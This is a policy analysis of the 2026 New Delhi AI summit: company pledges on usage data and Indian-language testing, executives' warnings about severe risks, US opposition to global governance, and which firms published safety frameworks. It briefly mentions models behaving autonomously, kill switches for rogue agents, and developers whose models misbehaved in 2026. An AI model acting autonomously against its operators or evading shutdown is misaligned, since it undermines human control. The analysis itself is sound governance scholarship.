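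A data centre's location and design can make a large difference to how much local fresh water it uses. Reliance plans to cool Meta's data centre with desalinated seawater, which spares local groundwater but takes extra energy. This would be much harder in Delhi, which is hundreds of kilometres from the coast.

Electricity could be the tighter constraint. Ranjan cites forecasts that data centres' share of India's electricity consumption will rise from under 1 per cent to about 3 per cent by 2030. A very large site can need close to a gigawatt and its own high-voltage substation. India's grid already loses 16.64 per cent of the electricity generated, compared with a global average of 6 to 8 per cent. If utilities build new lines for data centres and spread the cost across all customers, even households that use very little electricity will help pay for them. Data centres also run diesel generators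 when the grid fails.

Reliance and Adani say they will supply their own renewable power. Ambani claimed a surplus of up to 10 GW, and Adani Group reports that over 10 GW of its planned 30 GW project at Khavda is already operating. Adani has promised another $55 billion for renewable energy, including battery storage, which a solar-powered data centre needs to run at night without the grid. These are substantial assets that most smaller operators lack.

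No law obliges either group to keep to these plans. India has no national policy on building and running data centres. The government never formally adopted a 2020 draft, which encouraged clean power but did not require it or regulate water use. At least nine states have their own policies, and they compete for investors by offering cheap land, capital subsidies and lower electricity tariffs. Few of these policies mention sustainability, and those that do make it voluntary. The IT ministry consulted industry representatives on a new national draft in August 2025 but had not published it when Ranjan wrote his essay.

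## What company leaders, officials and critics said about risk

While their companies were announcing data centres and partnerships, several chief executives warned from the summit's main stage that AI could help people create new diseases or behave in ways nobody intended. Such a warning does not commit a company to anything unless the company also says what it will do, or refuse to do, in terms that outsiders can check later.

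The table shows how that distinction applies to five speeches. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian developer Sarvam, spoke on 20 February, and the other four speakers spoke on 19 February.

| Speaker | Risks named | Action asked of governments | Promise for the speaker's own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | New pathogens, dictators with very powerful AI, new kinds of war, concentrated power, lost jobs | Urgent regulation; perhaps an international body | Nothing specific |
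| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Autonomous behaviour of models, misuse by individuals and governments, lost jobs | Cooperation on safety tests and on economic policy | Sharing data on AI's economic effects |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Very fast change that nobody fully understands | International dialogue and cooperation | Nothing specific on risk |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | An "AI divide", upheaval at work, loss of trust | Rules that address "key risks"; AI in public services | Infrastructure and training |
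| Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam | India becoming a "digital colony" | Continued support for Indian developers | Efficient models built from scratch in India |

### Warnings about severe risks

Altman gave the most alarming speech. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said early versions of "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away. By this he meant AI that could run a large company better than any executive or do better research than the best scientists. He said that more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028, but acknowledged that OpenAI could be wrong.

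Altman's main example of a severe risk was open-source biological models that could help people create pathogens. Anyone can download such a model, so one developer's precautions are not enough, and Altman called for a society-wide defence. He did not say what this would consist of, but it might include better monitoring of outbreaks and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA.

Altman is right that a careful developer cannot stop a careless one, but his example was about other people's models, and OpenAI's own could also be dangerous. Before the summit, Butchello, a biosecurity specialist at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned that people could misuse their models to cause biological harm. Altman did not mention the Seoul commitments, which OpenAI signed and which were about what a developer does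 when its own models could be dangerous.

He instead defended "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing increasingly capable models one after another so that society has time to adapt, and said it had worked "surprisingly well so far". A company can combine this practice with the Seoul commitments by testing each new model against a risk threshold before release. Without a threshold, though, iterative deployment only gives a company a reason to keep releasing models, and past success is weak evidence about a model with new capabilities.

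Altman also argued that sharing control of AI widely means accepting that some things will go wrong in order to avoid one enormous failure, permanent totalitarian rule. This trade is reasonable if society can recover from the smaller failures, but much less so if one of them is an engineered pandemic, which wide access to biological models would make more likely. His argument therefore requires the "resilience" he called for to be very good.

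Altman's most ambitious request was for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. An AI equivalent would presumably need access to data centres or unreleased models. It would presumably also need American consent, since most of the leading developers are in the United States. Altman said the body should be able to respond quickly as circumstances change. He did not say what powers it should have, or offer to open OpenAI's models to outside inspectors in the meantime.

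Amodei came closest to accepting a duty. In Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he named three concerns: the autonomous behaviour of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. On displacement, he made promises that people could check, saying Anthropic would join the New Delhi commitments, share more of its economic data with the Indian government, and bring together economists, labour leaders and policymakers to discuss how to adapt. On the other two, he offered an invitation, saying that Anthropic would "like to work with India" on testing models for safety and security risks. He did not name a model, a date or an Indian institution to run the tests.

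Hassabis told the summit that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was perhaps less than five years away. In *TIME*'s *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, Perrigo (2026) described this as an apparent halving of Hassabis's earlier forecast of five to ten years. But Hassabis had said "five to eight years" at another session the day before, according to IANS's *AGI on the horizon, AI a huge opportunity for India's youth* (2026), so he was probably speaking loosely rather than sharply revising his forecast.

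Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He recommended using the scientific method to learn what AI systems can do, then building guardrails and monitoring systems, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). These steps resemble the first ones in the Seoul commitments, but Hassabis left out the risk thresholds and the promise to stop if risks could not be kept below them. He also spoke of what "we" should do, without saying which tests Google DeepMind would run.

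In a BBC interview during the summit, he called for urgent research into the threats from AI and "smart regulation" for "the real risks", according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). When the BBC asked whether he could slow the technology down to give experts more time, he replied that his company was only one of many. That is a fair description of a competitive industry, and it is also why each company was asked to make the same promise to stop in the Seoul commitments.

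Google DeepMind published a post about its work in India the same week, *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026). The company filed it under "Responsibility & Safety", although the title is about science and education. A broad definition of safety can make a company appear to publish more on severe risks than it does.

### Warnings about exclusion

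Pichai and Raghavan were mainly worried that people would have too little access to AI or control over it. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, the prepared text of his speech, Pichai (2026) said, "We cannot allow the digital divide to become an AI divide." He backed this with projects including four new undersea cable systems between the United States and India and a professional certificate in using AI at work. He also mentioned SynthID, a tool that helps people check whether online content is authentic.

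These are more concrete than anything Altman or Hassabis offered, but they address access, skills and trust in what people see online. Pichai assigned the "key risks" to governments, as regulators, and did not say what those risks were.

Raghavan argued that India must understand AI "from the foundational level" or depend on other countries for a technology that affects every part of life. He said Sarvam could not have trained its language models from scratch without a grant of government computing time. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) contains nothing on severe risks from the models themselves.

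That omission is partly reasonable. Raghavan compared Sarvam's largest model with one that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a year earlier, and he acknowledged that the state of the art had since improved. Sarvam's models are therefore unlikely to have dangerous capabilities that the leading ones lack. But Raghavan also did not discuss impersonation, which is a more immediate risk. Sarvam sells software that dubs a recording into another language while preserving characteristics of the speaker, and its systems already handle more than a million minutes of voice conversation a day. A fraudster could use similar software to call someone in a relative's voice.

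According to Digital Watch, Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks used the CEO Roundtable to call for kill switches built into AI systems and for accountability when AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own) cause harm. He also described a security centre in Bengaluru with 1,500 staff. His company would profit from demand for such controls, but operators do need to be able to shut down an agent that goes wrong.

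### The American position

The United States government opposed most of what Altman had asked for. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and spoke on 20 February, the day after Altman. He said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). That would rule out an inspection agency with powers over American companies.

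Kratsios argued that policies focused on "safety and speculative risks" discourage competition, protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had neglected for decades out of fear. He welcomed the summits' change of emphasis from safety to action and then to impact, but said it might be only cosmetic because too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

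He said rules that protect the public are necessary because people will not use AI they do not trust. He also said the Trump administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. But he thought such rules should be local, because people's needs differ from place to place.

His point about competition has some merit. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety testers more easily than startups can, so expensive rules that apply to everybody favour large companies. But the Seoul commitments applied only to the most advanced models, so their cost fell mostly on the established companies he worried rules would protect. Local rules also suit some harms better than others, since an Indian state can regulate an AI tool that sorts its school applications but not a model abroad that helps someone create a pathogen.

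Kratsios also said in the speech that real sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology", and he left little doubt that he meant American technology. He said that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country, and that American companies could build AI infrastructure abroad that the customer would own.

Several new programmes were meant to support such sales. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in its export packages, a new World Bank fund would help with financing, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers. A country that lacked the money and engineers for a data centre could get one much sooner this way.

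Kratsios told delegates that the previous administration had restricted AI exports and placed India in a "supposed second tier", and that President Trump had repealed those rules. The offer is weak because a later president could restore them, and customers might then lose access to newer chips and models. *Scaling the summit*, an article in *Shaastra*, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, joked that Kratsios's version of sovereign AI turned out to be made in America.

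His premise was less controversial than his conclusion. Brookings found that many panellists in New Delhi accepted that the scale of foundation models was a barrier for most countries, and preferred to focus on specific national needs. Raghavan, who insisted that India must train its own models, still relied on imported chips to do so.

### The Indian government's case for access and deployment

Prime Minister Modi opened the summit by saying that in AI "India sees opportunity", according to the Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026). He said that India has a sixth of the world's people, the world's largest youth population and its biggest pool of technical talent, and that it adopts new technology at an unprecedented pace. On this view, a country with those advantages loses more by waiting than a rich country does, because its people have more to gain from cheap medical advice or better teaching.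 Modi also told the leaders' meeting that AI companies carry a very significant responsibility, NDTV (2026) reported, though he apparently left them to decide how to meet it.

Nandan Nilekani does not speak for the Indian government, but he was the architect of Aadhaar, its digital identity system. In a discussion with Amodei, he said that Aadhaar covers 1.4 billion people and that Indians make 20 billion transactions a month on UPI, the national payment system. He said he had learned from both systems that spreading a technology takes institutions, negotiation with existing businesses and public trust as well as good software, according to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

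Nilekani proposed packaging what works in one place for use in others. Each "diffusion pathway" would combine software with guardrails, arrangements for sharing data and advice on which institutions need to cooperate. A coalition that includes Anthropic, Google, the Gates Foundation and the UN Development Programme aims to produce 100 pathways by 2030. If a state government has already worked out how to give farmers reliable advice, another country could avoid many of that government's mistakes.

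He also gave a reason to think deployment could reduce risk. He said harmful uses of AI were spreading faster than beneficial ones, and that people whose only experience of AI was deepfakes and higher electricity bills would turn against it. He compared this with blue-collar workers' resentment of globalisation. Useful services in health, education and farming might prevent such a backlash, but they would not stop anyone from using a model to design a weapon.

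The possible economic gains seem to strengthen the case for speed. Amodei suggested that advanced AI might produce annual growth of 25 per cent in India, compared with 10 per cent in rich countries, though he conceded that the numbers might "sound absurd", according to Perrigo. An economy growing at 25 per cent doubles in just over three years, so a year's delay would be very expensive. No country of India's size has sustained growth at that rate, and Amodei's company sells the technology that is supposed to produce it. But even a few extra percentage points would matter a great deal to poor households, so it is hard to dismiss the Indian position as indifference to danger.

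### Reactions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the loss of control over AI, thought it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments. A company that regularly signs public promises may find it harder to refuse a demanding one later. But companies had already begun this habit with the Seoul commitments, and the New Delhi pledges required less, so the precedent could also make demanding promises easier to refuse.

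Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, said that the risks people discussed in the corridors did not make it into the official outcome. Altman and Amodei also raised severe risks from the main stage, which suggests that the gap was even wider than he described. Perrigo reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty, after organisers restricted entry at short notice. Amodei later called the summit "extremely disorganised" in a June interview that The Wire covered.

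Two other participants disagreed about the language of the summit. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI auditing startup Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that she liked India's framing because it made happiness and welfare credible subjects for an AI summit. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, thought speakers had used the right words to make AI's advance seem inevitable, and said she was still waiting for discussions of job losses, electricity and the impact on artists. Altman, Amodei and Pichai did mention jobs, but Altman's reassurance that people always find new and better work does little to help an Indian programmer decide what to retrain for, and only Amodei proposed a discussion with labour leaders.

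Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that the summit could have achieved much on frontier AI. He told Perrigo that companies develop these systems almost entirely in the United States, with a little in China, so other governments have no leverage to force a global conversation. This may be too pessimistic, because governments that control access to many users have some bargaining power. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States, and Altman said over 100 million Indians use ChatGPT every week. To use that power, however, governments would have to threaten their own citizens' access to AI.

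### Testing four explanations for the missing commitments

No company made a new commitment on severe risks in New Delhi, possibly because India had other priorities, the United States objected, companies preferred lighter promises, governments had moved safety work elsewhere, or some combination of these. Most of the evidence is public statements, which are a poor guide to motive because a minister courting investors will talk about opportunity regardless of what happened in the negotiations. The governments' declaration and the companies' pledges were separate texts, so an explanation can fit one but not the other.

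India chose equitable impact as its theme long before the summit. IGF's *Open Forum #82 Catalyzing Equitable AI Impact* (2025) is a transcript of a session at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, where speakers were already discussing the coming summit. The two pledges fit that theme closely, since one would inform policy on jobs and the other would help people who do not speak English. Jett and Perlo (2026), in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, summarised India's pitch as a future for AI that people outside Washington and Beijing would help to shape. A pledge about American laboratories' internal testing would have done little for that pitch.

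The Paris summit also had a broad agenda, but its drafters still noted the companies' earlier promises. India had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and set up a working group on safe and trusted AI for its own summit. A third pledge renewing the Seoul commitments would not have weakened the other two.

The best evidence of why the final pledges left out severe risks would be their first draft and the letters in which Indian officials invited companies to sign. If the first draft also left out these risks, the host's priorities would probably be enough to explain the omission. Otherwise, researchers would need to find out who asked for the pledge on severe risks to be removed.

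Kratsios's speech is the most direct evidence that a government, in this case that of the United States, disliked the subject of risk. He gave it a day after the minister announced the pledges and ten days after the date of the settled draft of the declaration, so the speech itself cannot have changed either text. But the policy behind it was already public. Vice President Vance had set it out in Paris a year earlier, and Kratsios said the administration had repeated its position "many times".

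Indian officials also had a reason to accommodate Washington. According to Common Dreams, Ashwini Vaishnaw said on 20 February that there was "huge consensus" on the declaration and that he was trying to maximise the number of countries endorsing it. Doing so would tend to mean leaving out anything a major power might refuse to sign.

Kratsios's objection to global governance explains the declaration better than it explains the companies' pledges, because the Seoul commitments are voluntary and companies interpret them themselves. Two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, appeared on the list of Seoul signatories in February 2025, when Trump was president. American pressure on companies may have been indirect. A company that hopes for government help with exports, or for favourable rules at home, has an incentive not to sign something the White House might dislike, even if nobody tells it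 not to.

The timing of the American endorsement is also puzzling. On 20 February, Common Dreams still expected the United States to stay out, but the country appeared on the final list. American officials might have secured acceptable wording early and kept their intentions private, or decided at the last minute that a text without obligations was harmless. Their written comments on the drafts would show which. Any correspondence between the White House and the American signatories, or an account by an Indian official who negotiated with both, would be useful for understanding the pledges.

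The speeches fit well with the explanation that companies prefer lighter promises. On the most severe risks, executives asked governments to act or called for cooperation. Their promises for their own companies were about data, training and infrastructure, which either cost relatively little or help sell AI. Competition gives them a strong reason to do this, because a company that promises to withhold a dangerous model loses customers if its rivals release theirs. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, told Perrigo that intense competition and the pursuit of profitable AI were among the obstacles to global cooperation.

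The same incentive also allows a more generous reading, in which an executive sincerely wants strict rules for every developer but refuses a voluntary promise that only careful companies would keep. Altman's request for regulation fits this reading, but he may equally have been asking for something he did not expect to get. Amodei's offer to work with India on safety testing suggests that not every company wanted to avoid the subject. Seven of the signatories had already made more demanding promises in Seoul, and nothing in New Delhi withdrew them.

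Nobody has reported that a company was offered a stronger pledge and turned it down, and this is the main gap in the evidence. The companies may have just signed the text the Indian government gave them. Marked-up drafts from their lawyers would show whether the companies weakened the text, and minutes of any meeting between Indian officials and the thirteen signatories would show who proposed the two subjects. Without these records, the speeches show only that the lighter promises suited the companies.

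By 2026 governments had more places to discuss the dangers of AI than at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. The UN General Assembly had created a Global Dialogue on AI governance for governments and others to exchange experience and good practice, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A new UN scientific panel on AI was calling for shared standards and monitoring, Common Dreams reported. The American government announced that its National Institute of Standards and Technology would help develop standards for secure AI agents. National AI security institutes were testing models, and some laws and company policies included parts of what companies had promised in Seoul.

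None of these is a full substitute for a company's promise to stop. The UN dialogue is a forum for discussion, and Kratsios singled it out as an example of the fear he wanted to end. Standards for agents can help keep an AI assistant from leaking passwords, but they do not determine when a model is too dangerous to release. Shortly before the summit, Butchello still saw it as a critical moment for work on AI and biology, which suggests that specialists in that field did not think they had found a better venue.

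Governments may have left severe risks out of the summit because they had agreed to deal with them at other venues, or specialists may have gone to those venues because the summits' organizers had lost interest. Planning papers from the governments that run AI security institutes, and minutes of the institutes' joint meetings, could show whether officials made that agreement. If they did not, the subject may have dropped off the summit's agenda before anyone had agreed where companies should renew their promises.

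## What signatories have published on usage and languages

Companies made two promises in New Delhi, and outsiders can already check some of the results. By October 2026, at least three signatories (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) had published studies of how people use AI. All three had started this work before they signed the pledge.

The table lists publications relevant to either pledge. "Not established" means the evidence is inconclusive, so a company with that entry may well have published something.

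| Signatory | Publication | Date | Begun before the summit? | Global South coverage | Cites the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Economic Index | Editions in September 2025, January 2026 and March 2026 | Yes | India and many others; 116 countries ranked | Not established for the March edition |
| Anthropic | Brief on use in India | Undated; data from November 2025 | Yes | India, with figures for states | No |
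| Anthropic | Tests on farming and law | Announced in February 2026 | Related language work, yes | India | Not established |
| Microsoft | AI Diffusion Report | An edition was out by 17 February 2026 | Yes | Compares the Global North and South | No; that edition predates it |
| Microsoft | Samiksha, a set of health tests | Not established | Not established | India | Not established |
| OpenAI | Study of ChatGPT use | September 2025 | Yes | Includes low- and middle-income countries | No; predates it |
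| OpenAI | IndQA, a test of knowledge about India | November 2025 | Yes | India | No; predates it |
| Amazon, Cohere, Google, Meta | Not established | – | – | – | – |
| BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam AI, Soket AI | Not established | – | – | – | – |

The table leaves out the two unnamed signatories. Nobody can hold them to a deadline without knowing who they are, and the announcement ceremony doesn't settle that. In Digital Watch's transcript, the minister calls twelve company leaders to the stage by first name only.

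### How Anthropic turns conversations into statistics

The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the fourth edition (January 2026), the company sampled about a million conversations from the free and paid consumer versions of Claude.ai, held between 13 and 20 November 2025.

Software then matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A request to fix a web page, for example, would count towards a task that web developers perform. Anthropic estimated each user's country from their internet address and published the number of conversations by task and place. It ranked only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample, because smaller numbers would be unreliable. The cutoff is sensible, but the countries it excludes are likely to be small or poor ones, which the pledge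 was supposed to help.

In its brief on India, Anthropic reports that the country accounted for 5.8 per cent of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States. Software-related tasks made up 45.2 per cent of Indian use, the highest share in the world. Just over half of Indian use came from Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi. An Indian labour ministry could learn a fair amount about programmers in Bengaluru from these figures but very little about farm workers in Bihar.

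Using O*NET adds to that problem because it describes the American labour market. It has good categories for software engineers and probably much worse ones for someone who farms two acres, drives a rickshaw in the dry season and sells phone credit.

### The per-person measure

India's high share of total use mostly reflects its population. To correct for this, Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population:

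usage index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

A country with 10 per cent of the working-age people scores 1 if it has 10 per cent of the use and 0.5 if it has 5 per cent.

India scored 0.28 and came 98th of 116 countries in the March 2026 edition, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026). In other words, Indians of working age used Claude a little over a quarter as much as they would if use were spread evenly. If India had 20 per cent of the working-age population in the comparison, a score of 0.28 would mean 5.6 per cent of total use. (The 20 per cent is only for illustration. The 5.8 per cent in the India brief comes from the November sample, so it should not be combined with the March score.)

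The score had barely moved since September 2025, when Anthropic put India at 0.27, Indonesia at 0.36, Nigeria at 0.2 and Singapore at 4.6. By those figures, the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 17 times as much as one in India. According to the India brief, India's position is about what its income per person would predict. This suggests that better language support alone would not close the gap.

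### What OpenAI and Microsoft measure instead

OpenAI's September 2025 study, written with outside economists, is similar in design to Anthropic's. OpenAI used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of ChatGPT messages from consumer accounts, so no researcher had to read them. But it mostly used its own categories, such as practical guidance, seeking information and writing. By mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. In its brief, Anthropic classified 46 per cent of Claude.ai conversations worldwide as work, and 51.3 per cent of Indian ones.

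These results can both be correct, because the two products attract different people and one study counts messages while the other counts conversations. But a government that wanted to know how much AI use is for work would get very different answers from the two companies.

Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI at all, including other companies' products. It starts with anonymised data from Microsoft's software and adjusts for the devices people own, internet access and population. Business Report (2026) gives the results as 24.7 per cent in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South. The first figure is 1.75 times the second, which Smith and Crampton round up to "roughly twice".

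Counting people and counting conversations can rank countries in opposite orders. Suppose that in one country 40 of every 100 adults have one conversation a week with an AI system, while in another only 10 of every 100 do, all of them programmers, but they have 20 each. Microsoft's method, which counts people, would rank the first country higher, by 40 per cent to 10 per cent, whereas a count of conversations would rank the second higher, by 200 a week to 40.

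Microsoft's measure is better for questions about access, but it depends more on assumptions, especially in India, where many people go online only by phone and Microsoft's software is mostly on computers. Anthropic's data are much more informative about what people do with AI.

### What the usage figures leave out

Each of the conversation studies covers one company's customers, so India's low score on Anthropic's index reflects use of Claude and is weaker evidence about AI use in India than it seems. Sam Altman claimed that ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India, which would be roughly a tenth of the country's working-age population if all of them were adults.

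Business use is a larger gap. The data Anthropic (2026) released with the January edition include both consumers and firms, but the country breakdowns cover only Claude.ai. If a bank in Mumbai used Claude through software from Infosys, its requests would not appear in India's figures.

The usage pledge is also meant to produce evidence on productivity, according to Global Government Forum. The closest evidence in Anthropic's brief is an estimate that Indian users finish tasks in 14.8 minutes that would take 3.8 hours without AI, a 15-fold speedup compared with 12-fold worldwide. Anthropic inferred these times from the conversations and did not time anyone working without Claude. People also tend to bring an AI system the tasks it is good at, so the estimate does not show that Indian workers are 15 times as productive overall.

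The company is also interpreting its own data, and it has a product to sell. The brief concludes that "embracing AI autonomy appears to be serving Indian users well", partly because Indians often use Claude for tasks they could do alone. But people could have done 84.6 per cent of the Indian tasks without AI, a lower share than the 87.9 per cent worldwide. Data on how much people delegate to Claude also do not show whether they were better off for it.

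Outsiders can correct some of this because Anthropic publishes the aggregated data. They could recalculate India's index or group the tasks differently, but without the conversations they could not check whether a "software" task was a professional's work or a student's homework. The Sunday Guardian reports that companies may share usage data directly or through international collaborations. Giving a few vetted researchers access to samples of conversations would be the most useful way to do this, if it protected users' privacy.

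### How a test of Indian languages works

In November 2025, three months before the summit, OpenAI released IndQA, an example of contextual evaluation by a signatory. More than 250 Indian experts, including journalists, linguists and scholars, wrote its 2,278 questions on subjects such as food, law, literature and religion. The questions are in 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. The experts wrote directly in these languages, which avoids the usual problems with translation.

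Most of the questions can't be answered in one word, so the experts also wrote marking criteria for each, with points attached. An answer about a regional festival might earn four points for explaining the festival's origin, four for describing the ritual correctly and two for not confusing it with a similar festival elsewhere. A second AI model marks the answer against these criteria. An answer that met only the first two would score 80 per cent.

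OpenAI kept only questions that most of its best models at the time had failed. GPT-5, its leading model at the launch, scored about 35 per cent. That result is almost a year old, and newer models have probably done better. Because OpenAI chose the questions for their difficulty, the score does not measure how well GPT-5 would answer ordinary questions about India. Comparing it with the scores of other companies' models would also be unfair, because OpenAI did not use those models to select the questions.

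MILU is a test from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. It has nearly 80,000 multiple-choice questions in ten Indian languages and English, many of them from Indian national and state examinations. The score is the percentage of correct answers. In AI4Bharat's own tests in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with a little under three-quarters correct.

MILU's multiple-choice questions are easy to mark objectively, but the format is very different from real use. A farmer asking about a diseased crop, for example, does not give the model four answers to choose from. Published examination questions may also have been in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorization.

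### Why scores may not compare across languages

IndQA has different questions in each language, so a model that scores 45 per cent in Hindi and 30 per cent in Telugu is not necessarily worse at Telugu. The Telugu questions may be harder. Translating one set of questions into every language would fix this, but would bring back questions written for people in other circumstances.

The marking can also be less reliable in some languages. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages to check models' safeguards. AI judges' verdicts differed materially from human experts' in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. That exercise was about safety, and IndQA's detailed criteria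 may help its automated marker, but a low Telugu score on IndQA could still be partly due to marking errors.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends checking AI judges separately in each language before relying on them. It also wants developers to report how often human raters disagreed, and to give results for each language rather than a single average. A developer could raise its average by improving in Hindi while getting worse in Odia.

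Its paper, published on 7 July 2026, is one of the few industry documents that cite the New Delhi commitments. It uses them to argue for more multilingual testing of severe risks from weapons and cyberattacks, which goes further than the minister's description of the pledge. The paper offers guidance but no test results for any member's models, so it doesn't fulfil the pledge on their behalf.

It also recommends keeping the most sensitive tests private, whereas Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly. These positions are mostly compatible, since publishing detailed questions about making a weapon could endanger people but publishing questions about tuberculosis symptoms in Marathi would not. A company that kept its weapons questions private could still publish which languages they covered.

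Tests for one particular use, such as Samiksha, which Microsoft helped to develop with Indian community health workers, come closest to what the pledge describes. Anthropic announced in February that it was building tests on farming and law with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project. Experts from Digital Green and Adalat AI, two Indian non-profits, are helping. Anthropic intends to make the tests public, according to DESIblitz. Other developers could then run them, but users would still need to see Claude's scores.

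### Did the pledge change anything?

So far, there is little evidence that the pledges led signatories to do anything they were not already doing.

Anthropic published country-level usage figures five months before the summit and began its work on ten Indian languages about six months before its February announcement. Microsoft announced a five-part programme for the Global South on 17 February, two days before the pledges. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *Democratizing AI Building Trustworthy Systems for Everyone*, the five parts included multilingual AI and sharing data for policy, which are roughly the subjects of the two pledges. OpenAI released its usage study and IndQA in 2025.

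The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index came out after the summit, but it continued an existing series, and Anthropic would very probably have published it anyway. A signatory that already publishes such a series can therefore meet the deadline without changing its plans.

The pledge may still have some effect. Companies may have known about it for months, and some could have started work in anticipation. The February announcements about farming and law might be an example, although the dates alone cannot show that. Having made a public promise could also give a company somewhat more reason to keep publishing usage reports, even though they cost money and can be embarrassing, for instance if they show that customers are replacing staff.

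If Soket AI or Cohere, which have no earlier record, published a first usage report before the Geneva summit and said the pledge was the reason, that would be stronger evidence of the pledge's effect than a sixth or seventh edition from Anthropic. So would something new from an established publisher, such as a breakdown of business use by country. Citing the pledge without such a change is weak evidence, since a company can add a sentence about New Delhi to a report it had already planned.

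### What delivery by Geneva would look like

The usage insights are due by the 2027 summit, according to The Asia Group, but it is unclear whether a study from before February 2026 counts. The point was to learn more about how AI is spreading, so it would be reasonable to require data collected after signing.

For the usage figures to be useful to governments, companies would also need to share at least one set of categories, include business customers and break the results down by country. For the language pledge, a company could name the languages and uses it tested, explain who wrote and marked the questions, and publish the score for each language. It could then repeat the same tests on its next model, so that speakers of Telugu, for example, could see whether the model had improved in their language.

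No account of the pledges describes a procedure for Switzerland, which hosts the next summit, to review what signatories have published. DGA Group still expects participants to try to show progress by that summit, and says the United Arab Emirates will host the following one.

The most specific plan comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups. In *Building Momentum*, it promises to track progress on the commitments from all four summits and to hold regular calls, starting in spring 2026, to prepare recommendations for the Swiss. This tracking could at least establish who published what. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among Partnership on AI's founders, so its findings would be more convincing if someone without those ties checked them. *Building Momentum* also appears to attribute the emphasis on usage data to the governments'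 declaration, although usage data was the subject of the companies' separate pledge. A tracker would need to distinguish the two texts and record what each company was already publishing on 19 February 2026, so that existing data series are not mistaken for progress.

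## What became of the commitments on severe risks

Nothing companies signed in New Delhi required them to report on their Seoul commitments. The evidence on whether they kept those commitments comes mostly from the safety frameworks they have published, outsiders who graded them, and what two leading developers did in 2026 after their models misbehaved.

### Who published a framework

The twelve signatories that METR counted in December 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They include all seven companies known to have signed in both Seoul and New Delhi. Nvidia was the last of the twelve to publish. An earlier METR list includes the other eleven and records Nvidia as not yet having published.

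METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, names the other eight. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had published a summary of how it already governs AI, but no framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, but this framework is unlikely to cover the most capable models.

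A company whose models fall short of the Seoul definition of frontier AI can reasonably have no test results to report, but that is a weaker reason for publishing no policy at all. Naver and Cohere both published something, though they are not usually counted among the leading developers either.

All three Chinese signatories are among the six with nothing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes global compliance as patchy and says none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. It also reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory that did not sign in Seoul, published a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, along with results from its own risk evaluations. So a Chinese developer could evidently do this work if it wanted to.

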